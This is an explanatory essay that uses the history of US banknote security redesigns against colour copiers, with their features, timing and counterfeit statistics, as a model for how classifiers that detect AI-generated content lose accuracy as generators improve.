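# US banknote redesign against colour copiers as a model for the decay of AI-content detectors

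## What is being compared, and who has compared it before?

Since 1990 the United States Treasury has repeatedly added security features to its banknotes, because colour copiers, scanners and inkjet printers kept getting better at reproducing the old designs. It planned from the start to add more. Programs that detect AI-generated images, audio, video and text face a similar problem. New AI models produce different output from older ones, so a detector that works well on the older output may fail on the newer. It is an open question whether detectors can be repeatedly updated as they become obsolete, as the dollar has been, and the answer depends on how alike the two problems are.

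Banknote security and AI-content detection look most alike at the point when copying stopped requiring skill. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) describes this change for banknotes. In 1985 only two companies offered colour copiers, at more than $40,000 each. By 1992, 21 companies made colour copiers and printers, one copier sold for $13,500, and about 30,000 colour copiers were in use in the United States. Most new machines required "virtually no skill to operate", since built-in sensors and controls kept the results consistent. The value of fake notes made on office copiers was $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992.

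These were still small sums, and lithographic printing, usually done by professionals, accounted for 90 per cent of counterfeits. The committee nevertheless judged the casual counterfeiter the greatest threat to the currency. The Secret Service can usually find a lead on a professional gang, which prints in volume, buys special supplies and involves many people, but an office worker who copies a few twenties after hours leaves no leads. In the nine months to June 1993, the Secret Service counted 205 separate cases of inkjet counterfeiting, averaging about eleven notes each.

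Some thirty years later, AI-made media also became easier to produce. In the early years of deepfakes (AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person), Scientific American noted that anyone could download face-swapping software, but that a convincing result still took time, resources and skill. By the mid-2020s, a person without any of the three could get a passable photograph by typing a sentence into a consumer service.

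### Terms and a worked example

A *generator* is an AI model that produces images, audio, video or text. A *classifier*, or detector, is a program that estimates whether content is AI-generated from the content alone. Classifiers, shopkeepers and cash machines all depend on a *detection signal*, a measurable difference between genuine and fake items. The signal may be an *artefact*, an unintended trace that a generator or copier leaves in its output. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) lists odd frequencies in images, unusual word probabilities in text and the residue of voice synthesizers. The signal may also be a *security feature*, a property that the issuer builds into a genuine note because it is hard to copy and people or machines can check it.

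Detectors make two kinds of mistake. The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define them for text: a detector may take AI writing for human, or human writing for AI. Suppose that 100 fake photographs and 100 genuine ones go through a classifier, with this result:

| | Flagged as AI | Passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes | 90 | 10 |
| 100 genuine | 5 | 95 |

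The *true positive rate* is the share of fakes that the classifier flags, here 90 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, here 5 per cent. Neither figure means much alone, since a program that flagged everything would catch every fake. The results also depend on how many of the items are fake. If only 100 photographs in 10,000 are fake, the same classifier correctly flags 90 fakes and wrongly flags 495 genuine photographs.

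Most classifiers give each item a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as fake. With a lower threshold, the classifier flags more fakes but also more genuine items. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a random fake scores above a random genuine item. The 100 fakes and 100 genuine photographs make 10,000 possible pairs. If the fake has the higher score in 9,700 of them, the AUC is 0.97. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

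*Decay* is the fall over time in how well an unchanged detector separates new fakes from genuine items. Suppose a new generator appears, and the classifier in the example, with the same threshold, flags only 55 of the generator's 100 photographs. The true positive rate has dropped from 90 to 55 per cent. The false positive rate is still 5 per cent because the genuine photographs are the same, so an operator who watched only the false alarms would not notice the drop.

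*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) puts the task in statistical form. An item *X* comes either from the distribution of natural content or from that of AI content, and the detector has to choose between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: X \sim P_{\text{natural}}, \qquad H_1: X \sim P_{\text{AI}}$$

A new generator changes $P_{\text{AI}}$. The closer $P_{\text{AI}}$ comes to $P_{\text{natural}}$, the harder it is for any test to tell the two apart. *Watermarking across Modalities* therefore predicts that detectors will get worse as generators improve and their artefacts disappear.

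### Three places a signal can sit

Farid's *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI* divides forensic techniques into two groups. Passive techniques look for inconsistencies in a finished picture, such as a shadow that does not fit its object, and assume no knowledge of where the picture came from. Active techniques attach a mark or record an identifying fingerprint when someone creates the content with a camera or a generator. The comparison with money requires separating cameras from generators, because a central bank controls its own notes but not other people's copiers. A detection signal can therefore come from three places: the finished picture, the camera or the generator.

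| Where the signal sits | On money | In digital media | Who controls it | What a missing signal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the fake | Blurred fine lines | Odd frequencies, impossible shadows | Nobody by design; it depends on the forger's tools | The item is genuine, or the fake is a good one |
| A mark in the genuine article | Paper watermark | Signed provenance from a camera | The issuer, or whoever makes the recording | The item is suspect, provided all genuine items carry the mark |
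| A mark or block imposed by the copying machine | A copier that refuses banknotes | A digital watermark added by the generator | The maker of the copier or generator | The item is genuine, or came from a machine without the safeguard, or has lost its mark |

Classifiers mostly work by detecting flaws in the fake. They are convenient because they need nobody's cooperation, but they depend on flaws that nobody has committed to preserving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they have had only limited success on content that carries no mark or record of origin.

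Paper money relies chiefly on marks in the genuine notes. A paper watermark is an image formed by varying the thickness of the paper, visible against the light. *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007) used it to explain digital watermarks as something added to the real product to set it apart from counterfeits. The closest digital equivalent now is signed provenance, a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from that shows whether anyone has altered it.

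The National Research Council also wrote that deterrents against casual counterfeiters could be built into the currency or into scanning and copying equipment. AI generators can likewise put a hidden watermark in their output for software to detect. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes this as a collaboration between the generator's provider and the detector. In the European Union, providers have been legally required to mark their output since 2 August 2026, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes.

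### The hypothesis in four steps

If classifiers follow the course of banknotes, four things should be true of both.

1. **Copying improves.** Newer machines make fakes that are closer to the genuine article, or make them more cheaply and with less skill.
2. **A fixed signal loses value.** An unchanged security feature or classifier stops a smaller share of new fakes, at the same rate of false alarms.
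3. **The defender issues a new signal.** A redesigned note, or a classifier updated with newer examples, restores most of what was lost.
4. **The cycle repeats without end and without defeat.** There is always another signal to be had, and it arrives before the damage from the old one's failure becomes intolerable.

"Without defeat" is a modest standard, because people who work on banknotes do not expect to stop counterfeiting. The National Research Council wanted deterrents against professionals changed often enough "to make counterfeiting a large and difficult job". The survey *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019) concludes that dedicated professionals can only be delayed, by adding new features periodically. In *A Structural Solution to the Counterfeiting Cycle*, Ascenzo thinks counterfeiters will eventually work out each new feature, though Ascenzo is an executive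 at a supplier to the banknote industry and has an interest in the next one. A currency survives counterfeiting as long as fakes are rare enough that people accept notes without inspecting them. A classifier would meet the equivalent standard if each update again caught most AI content at a false positive rate its users could tolerate.

An episode from deepfake detection shows where the hypothesis might fail. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of facial skin, and some detectors identified deepfakes by the absence of this pulse. *Another Move in the Deepfake Creation/Detection Arms Race* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, describes research showing that high-quality deepfakes now carry over the heartbeat from their source video, although no forger had set out to defeat the test. The researchers suggested looking instead at how blood flow varies between regions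 of the face.

This resembles steps 2 and 3, except that the researchers had to find their new signal, whereas the Treasury can choose one and print it. A search may find nothing. Touradj Ebrahimi, whose laboratory at the Swiss technical university EPFL both makes and detects deepfakes, expects roughly that. In EPFL's article *Deepfake Arms Race*, he calls detection a game of cat and mouse that is "not winnable beyond the short term". If he is right, classifiers fail at step 4 however well they do on the other three.

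### Earlier comparisons with counterfeit money

The best-known comparison comes from the technical literature. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second model, the discriminator. They likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, and textbook accounts such as *Image Generation Models* (2026) still use the comparison. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into a picture *G(z)*, and the discriminator *D* estimates the probability that a picture is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to push *D(G(z))* towards 0 and the generator to push it towards 1. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise its score. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the police two duties, to allow legitimate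 money and to catch counterfeits, which correspond to the two error rates above.

This analogy draws on one part of the currency system, inspection. The discriminator, which plays the police, is used only during training, so the analogy doesn't describe detectors in public use. If the generator matched the real data exactly, the discriminator could do no better than chance. Half of its inputs are real, so its best possible answer would be a probability of one half for every picture, and the AUC would be 0.5.

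In 2023 two well-known authors drew on the law of counterfeiting instead. One of them, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, told a United Nations summit that bots posing as people could do to society "what fake money threatens to do to the financial system". Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots*, reported that Harari wanted prison for anyone who passed such bots off as human or let this happen on their platforms, but did not want to outlaw making them.

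Two months earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) had gone further in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, and called for penalties for both making and passing counterfeit people. He observed that counterfeit money is only a nuisance to most people, who do not examine every $20 bill, and partly credited the EURion constellation, a printed pattern that stops scanners and copiers from reproducing banknotes. He argued that AI companies should adopt a similar watermark, and that makers of phones, computers and televisions should install software that interrupts any fake message with a warning.

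Dennett therefore takes the block in copying machines as his model, but he would mark the fake instead of the genuine item. The EURion pattern on a genuine note stops the copier before a fake exists, whereas the recipient's device would react to Dennett's watermark after the fake was made. His scheme would also need cooperation from every maker of a generator and from the makers of the receiving devices, while the banknote scheme needs it from the makers of copying equipment.

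The philosopher John Danaher replied on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in a post titled *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* He first reads Dennett's case as an analogy in which counterfeit money deserves severe punishment because it undermines trust, and counterfeit people deserve the same because they are like counterfeit money. He finds that this reading does not fit the essay, because Dennett's concern is trust when he discusses money but freedom and democracy when he discusses people. Those larger claims rest on a prediction that harmful uses of the technology will overwhelm helpful ones, which Danaher suspects is too pessimistic. He says little about the watermarks, only that one may wonder how "sustainable and effective" they would be.

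Danaher's more original objection is historical. He takes up a comment by Tim Worstall and distinguishes debased coins, made with cheaper metal, from coins struck by someone other than the sovereign. Debased coins destroyed trust once people discovered them. Coins struck by others did not always destroy trust, but rulers often punished counterfeiters because these coins weakened the sovereign's control of the money supply. Danaher speculates that alarm about counterfeit people may similarly protect the privilege of educated workers, since some early studies found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most. He admits that this would not answer Dennett's fear of manipulation.

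The distinction between coins is relevant to detectors, but the speculation about motives has little bearing on them. A classifier tests only whether something came from the wrong source. That is enough for a banknote, since even a perfect note from the wrong press is worthless. A correct verdict is less useful to a newspaper reader than to a shopkeeper, because an AI-generated picture can illustrate something true and a real photograph can carry a false caption. Farid makes the same point about active marks, which are "agnostic as to the truthfulness or value of content".

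Nobody appears to have applied the redesign cycle to classifiers. Ascenzo describes the cycle for banknotes and mentions AI only as a help to counterfeiters. Writers on deepfakes describe arms races but don't discuss money. The closest precedent is a teaching story in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022). Police notice a flood of false money, and the counterfeiters respond with printers that control its weight better. The police then find that the new fakes have a different texture near the corners, and remove those too. As in the redesign cycle, the police lose one signal after another over repeated rounds, but in the story every signal is a flaw in the fakes, and the state never issues a new note.

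## How did each redesign defeat the copiers of its day?

When colour copiers arrived in the 1980s, the dollar had hardly changed since 1929, when, according to BankersOnline's *NEW Currency Issued*, the government made the notes smaller and gave each denomination its own portrait and back. Special paper and intaglio printing protected the notes. An intaglio press forces paper against an inked, engraved plate at 7,500 to 15,000 pounds per square inch, leaving fine, raised lines that people can feel. In the National Research Council's photographs of Alexander Hamilton's eye on the $10 note, magnified eleven times, the genuine lines were sharp, a lithographic fake lost some of the detail, and a photocopy lost more.

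However, the council's committee concluded that untrained staff, such as shop assistants, could not easily check any of the existing features. The redesigns therefore added features that copiers fail to reproduce. Some are too fine for a scanner to record, although better scanners can capture them. Others depend on light that never reaches the scanner's sensor, however good the scanner is.

### Series 1990: a hidden thread and tiny letters

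The first additions appeared on the Series 1990 $100 note, which reached the public in 1991, and then on the $50, $20 and $10. The rest of the design did not change. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing, the Treasury agency that prints the notes, began using paper with a strip of metallised polyester inside. This security thread was 1.4 to 1.8 mm wide and carried the letters "USA" and the denomination.

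A copier shines light on the face of a note and records the reflected light. The security thread is inside the paper and does not show in reflected light, so the copier reproduces blank paper where the thread should be. The thread and its lettering become visible when a person holds a genuine note up to a lamp and light passes through it.

The second addition was microprinting. The Bureau printed "THE UNITED STATES OF AMERICA" repeatedly around the portrait in letters six to seven thousandths of an inch (0.15 to 0.18 mm) high. The words look like a thin line to the naked eye but are legible under a magnifier. BankersOnline told bank staff that on a photocopy the line stays solid even under magnification.

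A digital scanner samples an image by measuring its brightness at evenly spaced points. At 400 dots per inch (dpi), the points are 25.4 ÷ 400 = 0.0635 mm apart. To record a dark line and the gap beside it, the scanner needs at least one point on each, so it cannot resolve a line and gap that together measure less than 0.127 mm. Doubling the resolution halves both distances.

| Scanner resolution | Distance between samples | Narrowest line pair it can resolve | Samples down a microprinted letter |
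|---|---|---|---|
| 400 dpi | 0.0635 mm | 0.127 mm | 2.4–2.8 |
| 600 dpi | 0.0423 mm | 0.085 mm | 3.6–4.2 |
| 1,200 dpi | 0.0212 mm | 0.042 mm | 7.2–8.4 |

A capital E has three bars and two gaps from top to bottom, so the scanner needs at least five samples down the letter to tell them apart. At 400 and 600 dpi it takes too few and the bars merge, but at 1,200 dpi it takes enough. If the bars are evenly spaced, the scanner needs about 830 dpi to separate them in the smallest letters and 710 dpi in the largest.

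The National Research Council was less optimistic than this calculation would suggest, and expected microprinting to weaken as 400 and 600 dpi machines spread. Simpler letters such as T and I need fewer samples to reproduce than E, and a forger needs only a line that looks roughly like lettering. In 1993, 600 dpi was already becoming the standard, and the Council expected 1,200 dpi to follow. Microprinting therefore began to lose its value within about two years of its introduction.

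The Bureau could not respond by shrinking the letters, because they were already as small as intaglio could print. The National Research Council put the dot of a 1,200 dpi printer at 0.032 mm, which is finer than intaglio can achieve in practice. Offset printing, which transfers ink from a flat plate via a rubber roller, could produce finer detail but would have added a production step.

Even a higher-resolution copier could not reproduce the thread, because copiers scan reflected light, which does not show it. Forgers had to imitate it, for example with a line of opaque white ink or a glued strip of paper. Eighteen months after the thread appeared, a skilled counterfeiter passed a note printed by lithography over a pasted imitation.

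Few people knew about the security thread, and older notes without it remained legal tender. By mid-1993 only about half of the $20, $50 and $100 notes in circulation had one, so a missing thread was weak evidence that a note was fake.

### How the Treasury chose the 1996 features

The principles behind the next design had been set out several years earlier, in advice from 1985 and 1987 that is reprinted in the National Research Council's *Conclusions and Recommendations from Previous National Materials Advisory Board Reports*. The 1985 committee thought that a single feature would normally defeat an opportunist with a copier, but that none could permanently stop a skilled professional. It recommended several features based on different technologies, in a design with room for more. The 1987 committee favoured different technologies because a single advance in copying was unlikely to defeat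 them all at once.

The 1987 committee ranked threads, paper watermarks and other changes inside the paper first among the candidates, because a copier reproduces only a surface. Patterns of very small dots and complex designs came next, followed by inks that change colour with the viewing angle. By 1993 these inks had improved, and the new committee considered them the most promising of the special inks it reviewed.

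For the near term, the 1993 committee recommended using at least some of five features:

- colour-shifting ink
- line patterns that produce moiré (false bands or ripples) when scanned
- a thread whose position or width varies with the denomination
- dots of varying size
- a paper watermark in a fixed place

The dots exploit the limited resolution of copiers. A designer can fill one area with many tiny dots and the area beside it with fewer, larger ones, so both look the same grey. A copier that loses the tiny dots reproduces the two areas in different shades, and a hidden word such as "VOID" appears. The National Research Council expected this to work only while the Bureau could print more finely than copiers could reproduce.

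The Treasury tested about 120 security devices, including some from other countries' notes, before settling on the new design. It looked for features that improved security, worked reliably, lasted in use and suited mass production. Copiers could not reproduce holograms, but every sample tested by 1993 had failed the Bureau's durability tests to some degree. Crumpling was especially damaging, and a counterfeiter could easily imitate a worn hologram.

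Some countries print half of an image on each side of a note so that the halves line up when the note is held up to the light. The Bureau could not align the two sides precisely enough to do this, because it printed the back first and the front later, and the pressure of intaglio printing stretched the paper.

The committee also advised the Bureau to consider adding some features without announcing them. The Bureau could then reveal them when a new threat emerged, and counterfeiters would have less time to practise.

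### Series 1996: fine lines, a watermark and colour-shifting ink

The redesigned $100 note appeared in March 1996. The Treasury publicised four of the five recommended features, all except the dots. The portrait was larger, which allowed more engraved detail. Moving it to one side left clear paper for the watermark and kept the face away from the central fold, where notes wear fastest. The microprinting and thread remained, but the thread now glowed under ultraviolet light and sat in a different position on each denomination.

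Fine concentric lines filled the background behind the portrait on the front and the building on the back. Copiers reproduce such lines badly because of *aliasing*. When a pattern is too fine for the scanner, the samples fall on slightly different parts of successive lines and trace out a coarser pattern that is not on the note. The National Research Council suggests demonstrating this by holding a pocket comb an inch or two above a set of concentric circles, which makes large ripples appear.

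Let *f* be the number of line pairs per millimetre on the note and *s* the number of samples per millimetre. If *f* is more than half of *s* but less than one and a half times *s*, the copy shows a false pattern with this frequency:

$$f_{\text{copy}} = |s - f|$$

A pattern with 15 line pairs per millimetre has lines about as fine as the strokes of the microprinting. A 400 dpi scanner takes 15.75 samples per millimetre, so its copy shows 0.75 false bands per millimetre, or one every 1.3 mm, which is easy to see. A 600 dpi scanner takes 23.6 samples per millimetre, and the false bands are 0.12 mm apart, too close together to attract much notice. A 1,200 dpi scanner takes 47.2 samples per millimetre, more than twice the number of line pairs, so it can record the true pattern.

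Evenly spaced lines work best against one scanner resolution. A pattern with many different spacings works against a wider range, because some part of it will be close to the sampling rate of almost any scanner. The National Research Council examined a pattern of rings that get steadily closer together towards the edge, and estimated that such designs could defeat scanners of up to at least 1,800 dpi.

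The committee did not expect this advantage to last. A manufacturer can remove the false bands with a filter that blurs the finest detail before the scanner samples it. Printer makers already offered software with a similar purpose, though it reduced the effect only modestly. A professional with a higher-resolution system would hardly notice the obstacle.

Moiré also shows that a new copying technology can create a detection signal. The 1987 committee dismissed one moiré design because analogue copiers would reproduce its visible bands. Digital copiers instead sample an image point by point, which adds false bands to the copy.

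The *paper watermark* repeats the portrait in the blank area beside it. Like the thread, it does not show in reflected light, so a copier misses it at any resolution. The United States had already used watermarked paper from 1869 to 1879 against a wave of counterfeiting that began in the Civil War. Forgers can imitate a watermark by printing on the paper with a fatty substance.

Every redesigned note except the $5 had colour-shifting ink in its lower-right numeral. The ink looked green from straight ahead and black from an angle. A copier scans the note from one fixed angle, so it records only one colour, and the ink it prints with looks the same from every direction.

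The colour comes from flakes about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which lie flat in the ink. Each has an aluminium core, with a transparent layer and a very thin film of chromium on both sides. Some light reflects from the chromium, and some passes through the transparent layer and reflects from the aluminium. The two reflections reinforce each other when the extra distance travelled equals a whole number *m* of wavelengths:

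$$m\lambda = 2nd\cos\theta$$

Here λ is the wavelength, *n* the refractive index of the transparent layer, *d* its thickness and θ the angle of the light inside it. A typical layer of magnesium fluoride has *d* = 400 nanometres and *n* = 1.38. When the layer is viewed straight on, the right-hand side is 1,104 nanometres, and *m* = 2 gives 552 nanometres, which is green. At a viewing angle of 45 degrees, the light bends to about 31 degrees inside the layer and the wavelength falls to 474 nanometres, which is blue. Other values of *m* give wavelengths outside the visible range. This simplified equation ignores small effects at the metal surfaces, but it agrees with the council's example of a film that shifts from green to blue. Other thicknesses and added dyes give other pairs of colours.

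Few factories could make the flakes, because the process requires depositing extremely thin films in a high vacuum. The ink cost about a hundred times as much as ordinary intaglio ink. A counterfeiter could use a metallic ink instead, but it would shine without changing colour, a difference the recipient would notice only by tilting the note.

### Background colour in 2003 and a moving ribbon in 2013

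The next generation, usually called Series 2004, began with a $20 note in October 2003. Its most obvious change was background colour. The $20 had green, peach and blue, and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *$10 Note Gets a New Look* (2005) describes the $10's colours as subtle shades of orange, yellow and red.

Colour was probably one of the weaker additions against copiers. The 1993 committee had written that colour was "not a great deterrent by itself", because colour printing had become so good. The committee had also heard that copiers had more trouble with the dollar's existing colours than with those of some multicoloured foreign notes. Pale tints gave some protection because they are hard to match exactly. Extra colours also make forgery on a printing press harder, because the forger needs more plates and has to align them.

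Changing the colour-shifting ink was more useful. The committee had found the available shifts noticeable but wanted more dramatic ones. On the new $20, $50 and $10, the numeral's ink shifted from copper to green instead of from green to black.

The $5 note of 2008 countered forgers who bleached genuine $5 notes and printed $100 designs on them. These fakes had the right feel, a real thread and a real watermark, although the watermark showed Lincoln instead of Franklin. The National Research Council had foreseen this danger in 1993 and recommended a different watermark for each denomination. The 1996 notes followed that advice, but people who glanced at the watermark saw a face and didn't check whose it was. The Bureau therefore replaced Lincoln's face with large and small numeral 5s and moved the thread to the other side of the portrait.

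The new $100 belonged to the same generation but did not appear until October 2013, with the series date 2009A on most early notes. It has a blue ribbon woven into the paper, with parts of it showing on the surface. The ribbon contains a sheet of microscopic lenses over an array of tiny images of bells and the number 100. The lenses and images have slightly different spacings, so each lens magnifies a slightly different part of the image beneath it, and the magnified parts together form larger pictures. This is moiré again, but here the issuer has built it into the genuine note. When someone tilts the note, each lens shows another part of its image and the pictures move. A copier records a single view and prints it as flat ink, without lenses.

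The same note has a copper inkwell with a bell inside it. The bell changes from copper to green when the note tilts, so it seems to appear and disappear, while the inkwell stays copper. The 1993 committee had seen a demonstration in which a patch of constant colour beside the special ink made its colour change easier to notice.

### Copying a feature and imitating it

Two of the main features work because copiers scan and print at limited resolution. The others depend on properties of the note that a copier does not record or reproduce.

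| Feature | Why a copier fails | Does higher resolution help the copier? | How a forger can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprinting | The letters are smaller than the scanner can resolve | Yes | Use a better scanner and printer |
| Fine-line patterns | Sampling produces false bands | Yes, and so does filtering | Use a better scanner, or a printing press |
| Security thread | It shows only when light passes through the paper | No | Glue in a strip or draw a line |
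| Paper watermark | It shows only when light passes through the paper | No | Print an imitation, or bleach a genuine note |
| Colour-shifting ink | The copier records one angle | No | Use metallic ink that does not change colour |
| Ribbon with lenses | The copier records one angle and prints no lenses | No | Attach a strip with images that do not move |

The features in the last four rows can still lose value, because forgers get better at imitating them and the public does not look closely, so an imitation does not have to be very accurate to pass. The National Research Council wrote that every feature should be regarded as "having a finite lifetime", and that a counterfeiter could simulate any combination with enough effort.

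Imitating a feature takes more effort than copying it. A better copier reproduces microprinting with no extra work per note, whereas a forger without special equipment has to add a thread or watermark to every note by hand. The committee therefore wanted each feature to require a different technique, so that the total work would discourage a casual counterfeiter. It also advised keeping most old features after new machines had defeated them, because they still stopped people with older equipment. The Bureau would eventually have to remove some to make room on the note.

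The artefacts that classifiers look for are more like microprinting than a security thread, because better generators can remove them, just as better copiers can reproduce microprinting. A digital photograph has nothing like the inside of the paper, where the thread sits, unless someone attaches information to it, such as a signed record of its provenance.

The 1993 committee considered a similar scheme for banknotes. The Bureau would mix short pieces of optical fibre into the paper, forming a different random pattern in each note. A machine would measure the pattern, encrypt the result with a secret key and print it on the note as a code. Anyone with a reader could decrypt the code with a public key and check that it matched the fibres. A copier could reproduce the code but not the three-dimensional pattern. A forger could make paper with a new pattern but could not produce a matching code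 without the secret key.

In trials, machines had read the patterns and printed the codes at the equivalent of more than 40 notes per second. The committee recommended further development but listed the idea among its longer-term options. A full check would have required a special reading device wherever people accepted cash, and the dollar's later public features do not include the scheme.

### How often the notes changed

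When the coloured $20 appeared in 2003, the government said it expected to introduce new designs every seven to ten years. The table lists the issue dates of the two completed generations and the planned years for the next one, which the Bureau calls Catalyst. The gaps are differences between calendar years.

| Note | First redesign | Second redesign | Gap | Catalyst (planned) | Planned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
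| $100 | 25 March 1996 | 8 October 2013 | 17 years | 2034 | 21 years |
| $50 | 27 October 1997 | 28 September 2004 | 7 years | 2028 | 24 years |
| $20 | 24 September 1998 | 9 October 2003 | 5 years | 2030 | 27 years |
| $10 | 24 May 2000 | 2 March 2006 | 6 years | 2026 | 20 years |
| $5 | 24 May 2000 | 13 March 2008 | 8 years | 2032 | 24 years |

The $1 is missing because, as the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Meaningful Access Program* explains, the law forbids changes to it.

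Only the first gaps for the $50 and $5 match the stated interval. The $20 and $10 changed sooner, and the $100 took more than twice the interval's lower end. The Bureau had planned to issue the new $100 in February 2011, but the paper creased during printing, which delayed the launch by more than two and a half years. Every planned gap before the Catalyst notes is at least twice the interval's upper end.

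The 1993 committee, by contrast, had thought that features might become obsolete faster as colour printers spread, and it recommended adding new ones before counterfeiting rose sharply. It also recognised that officials would have trouble agreeing on a change, or paying for it, while the threat still looked small.

The order of issue has changed too. The committee advised starting with the high denominations, because they are the most attractive to counterfeiters and stay in circulation longest. The 1996 series began with the $100. Catalyst is due to begin with the $10 and end with the $100. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign* attributes this order to "risk mitigation and counterfeiting concerns" without giving details.

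### Has the new $10 appeared?

By early December 2026 the government had not announced the design or release of the new $10 note. The Bureau normally unveils a design six to eight months before the note enters circulation. If it keeps to that practice, the new $10 will not enter circulation before mid-2027, even if the design is unveiled in December.

For years, official documents had given 2026 as the issue date. The Federal Reserve, which orders the notes from the Bureau, wrote in its print order for 2024 that production would have to start in 2025 for the note to be issued in 2026, and its order for 2025 repeated the 2026 date. But the Treasury Department's *Defendant's Status Report* (2026), filed in March in a lawsuit over access to currency for blind people, described the note only as "on schedule for production in 2026". Production had evidently not started in 2025, as the Federal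 Reserve had said it needed to.

Later evidence also suggests a delay. The Federal Reserve (2026) submitted a print order for 2027 in July that covers 173 to 198 million $10 notes but does not mention Catalyst. It lists "development testing" among the year's priorities. The Treasury Department's *Bureau of Engraving and Printing* says in its fiscal 2027 budget that work to develop the next family of notes will continue through 2026 and 2027. None of these documents announces a postponement. The Federal Reserve Board makes the final decision to start production, according to the American Council of the Blind's account of a meeting with the Bureau.

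A new series date does not by itself mean a redesign. In October 2026 the Bureau began selling sheets of Series 2025 $100 notes with President Trump's signature (CoinNews, *BEP Offers $100 Uncut Currency Sheets With Trump Signature*, 2026). These are not the Catalyst $100, which is due in 2034.

The $20 has been delayed for longer. In 2016 the Treasury announced that the abolitionist Harriet Tubman would replace Andrew Jackson on a note due in 2020. By 2018 the new $20 and other redesigns had slipped to at least 2026 (Morris, 2018, *The Harriet Tubman $20 Bill Plan Has Been Put on the Back*). The Bureau now schedules the $20 for 2030. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Tubman plan was not moving forward (Zimmermann, 2026, *Bessent says plan to put Harriet Tubman on $20 bill not moving*). The choice of portrait has little to do with defeating copiers, but new security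 features can't reach the public until the whole note is issued.

Little is public about how Catalyst will resist copying. Yolanda Ward, the Bureau's deputy director, told Currency News that the notes will keep the cotton and linen paper, intaglio printing, watermarks and microprinting. They will also have new, unspecified features that took more than a decade to research and test. The only new feature the Bureau has described is a raised mark that lets blind people identify the denomination by touch.

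## Did the redesigns keep counterfeits down?

Counterfeits became rarer among the notes that banks send to the Federal Reserve for checking. The Federal Reserve found 56.7 suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes in fiscal 1996, 21.1 in 2004 and 7.6 in 2023. The rate fell even though counterfeiters' equipment improved. According to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), fakes made with printers, scanners and copiers rose from less than 1 per cent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 to about 54 per cent by 2005. If a banknote design wears out in seven to ten years, the longer gaps between redesigns should also have helped counterfeiters.

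Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, gives these rates and a less reassuring measure, the value of fakes passed in the United States, which rose from $39.7 million in 2000 to $102 million in 2023. The Secret Service counts a fake as "passed" if someone spent it before anyone caught it, and as "seized" if the police found it first. The table's 1996 figure for passed fakes comes from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve (2000), the first of their three reports to Congress.

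| Fiscal year | Suspected fakes per million $100 notes checked | Fakes of all denominations passed in the US ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 56.7 | 29.8 |
| 2000 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 2004 | 21.1 | 43.4 |
| 2008 | 17.3 | 64.1 |
| 2012 | 12.3 | 80.6 |
| 2016 | 11.4 | 81.6 |
| 2020 | 8.4 | 99.6 |
| 2023 | 7.6 | 102.0 |

Growth in the amount of cash explains part of the difference. Currency in circulation rose from about $540 billion in 2001 to $2.3 trillion in 2023. If half of it was in the United States in both years, as Judson assumes for simplicity, the value of fakes passed fell by about half, from about $176 per million dollars of domestic cash in 2001 to $89 in 2023. The rate at the Federal Reserve fell further, by four-fifths between 2000 and 2023.

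The Federal Reserve sees only the fakes that shops and commercial banks have missed. In the mid-2000s the Secret Service received about five passed fakes for every one that the Federal Reserve found. By 2023 the ratio was about thirty to one. Either shops and banks had become better at catching fakes, or the fakes were easier to catch. In both cases the Federal Reserve's counterfeit rate would fall faster than the number of fakes that people were offered.

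At first, home printing replaced older methods more than it added to them. Inkjet fakes made up $0.8 million of the $29.8 million passed in 1996, and $15.7 million of the $36.6 million passed in 2003. The value of all other fakes fell from about $29 million to $21 million. But by 2005, inkjet fakes had reached $29 million and the total had risen to $56 million.

### Estimating the fakes in circulation

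None of these figures shows how many fakes are in circulation at any moment. Judson estimates that number in two ways.

One method of estimating the value of counterfeits applies the Federal Reserve's detection rate to all the notes in the country. In 2023 there were $1,866 billion of $100 notes worldwide. If 40 per cent of them were abroad, $1,120 billion were in the United States, and the detection rate of 7.6 per million gives $8.5 million in counterfeits. If 80 per cent were abroad, the estimate falls to $2.8 million. Smaller denominations add about $1.1 million. Judson treats these figures as minimums because the notes that reach the Federal Reserve have already gone through checks elsewhere.

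The other method starts from the fakes that the Secret Service receives. If the number in circulation is steady, then

$$S = F \times T$$

where *S* is the value of fakes in circulation, *F* the value passed per year and *T* the average time in years before someone catches a fake. People passed $76 million in fake $100 notes in 2023. If each lasted a month, about $6 million was in circulation at any time, and if each lasted three months, $19 million. Secret Service investigators find that a fake rarely survives more than a couple of transactions, so Judson favours a lifespan of about a month. Taking both methods and all denominations together, Judson puts the likely total at $15 million, or about one note in 80,000, and the upper limit at $30 million, or one in 40,000.

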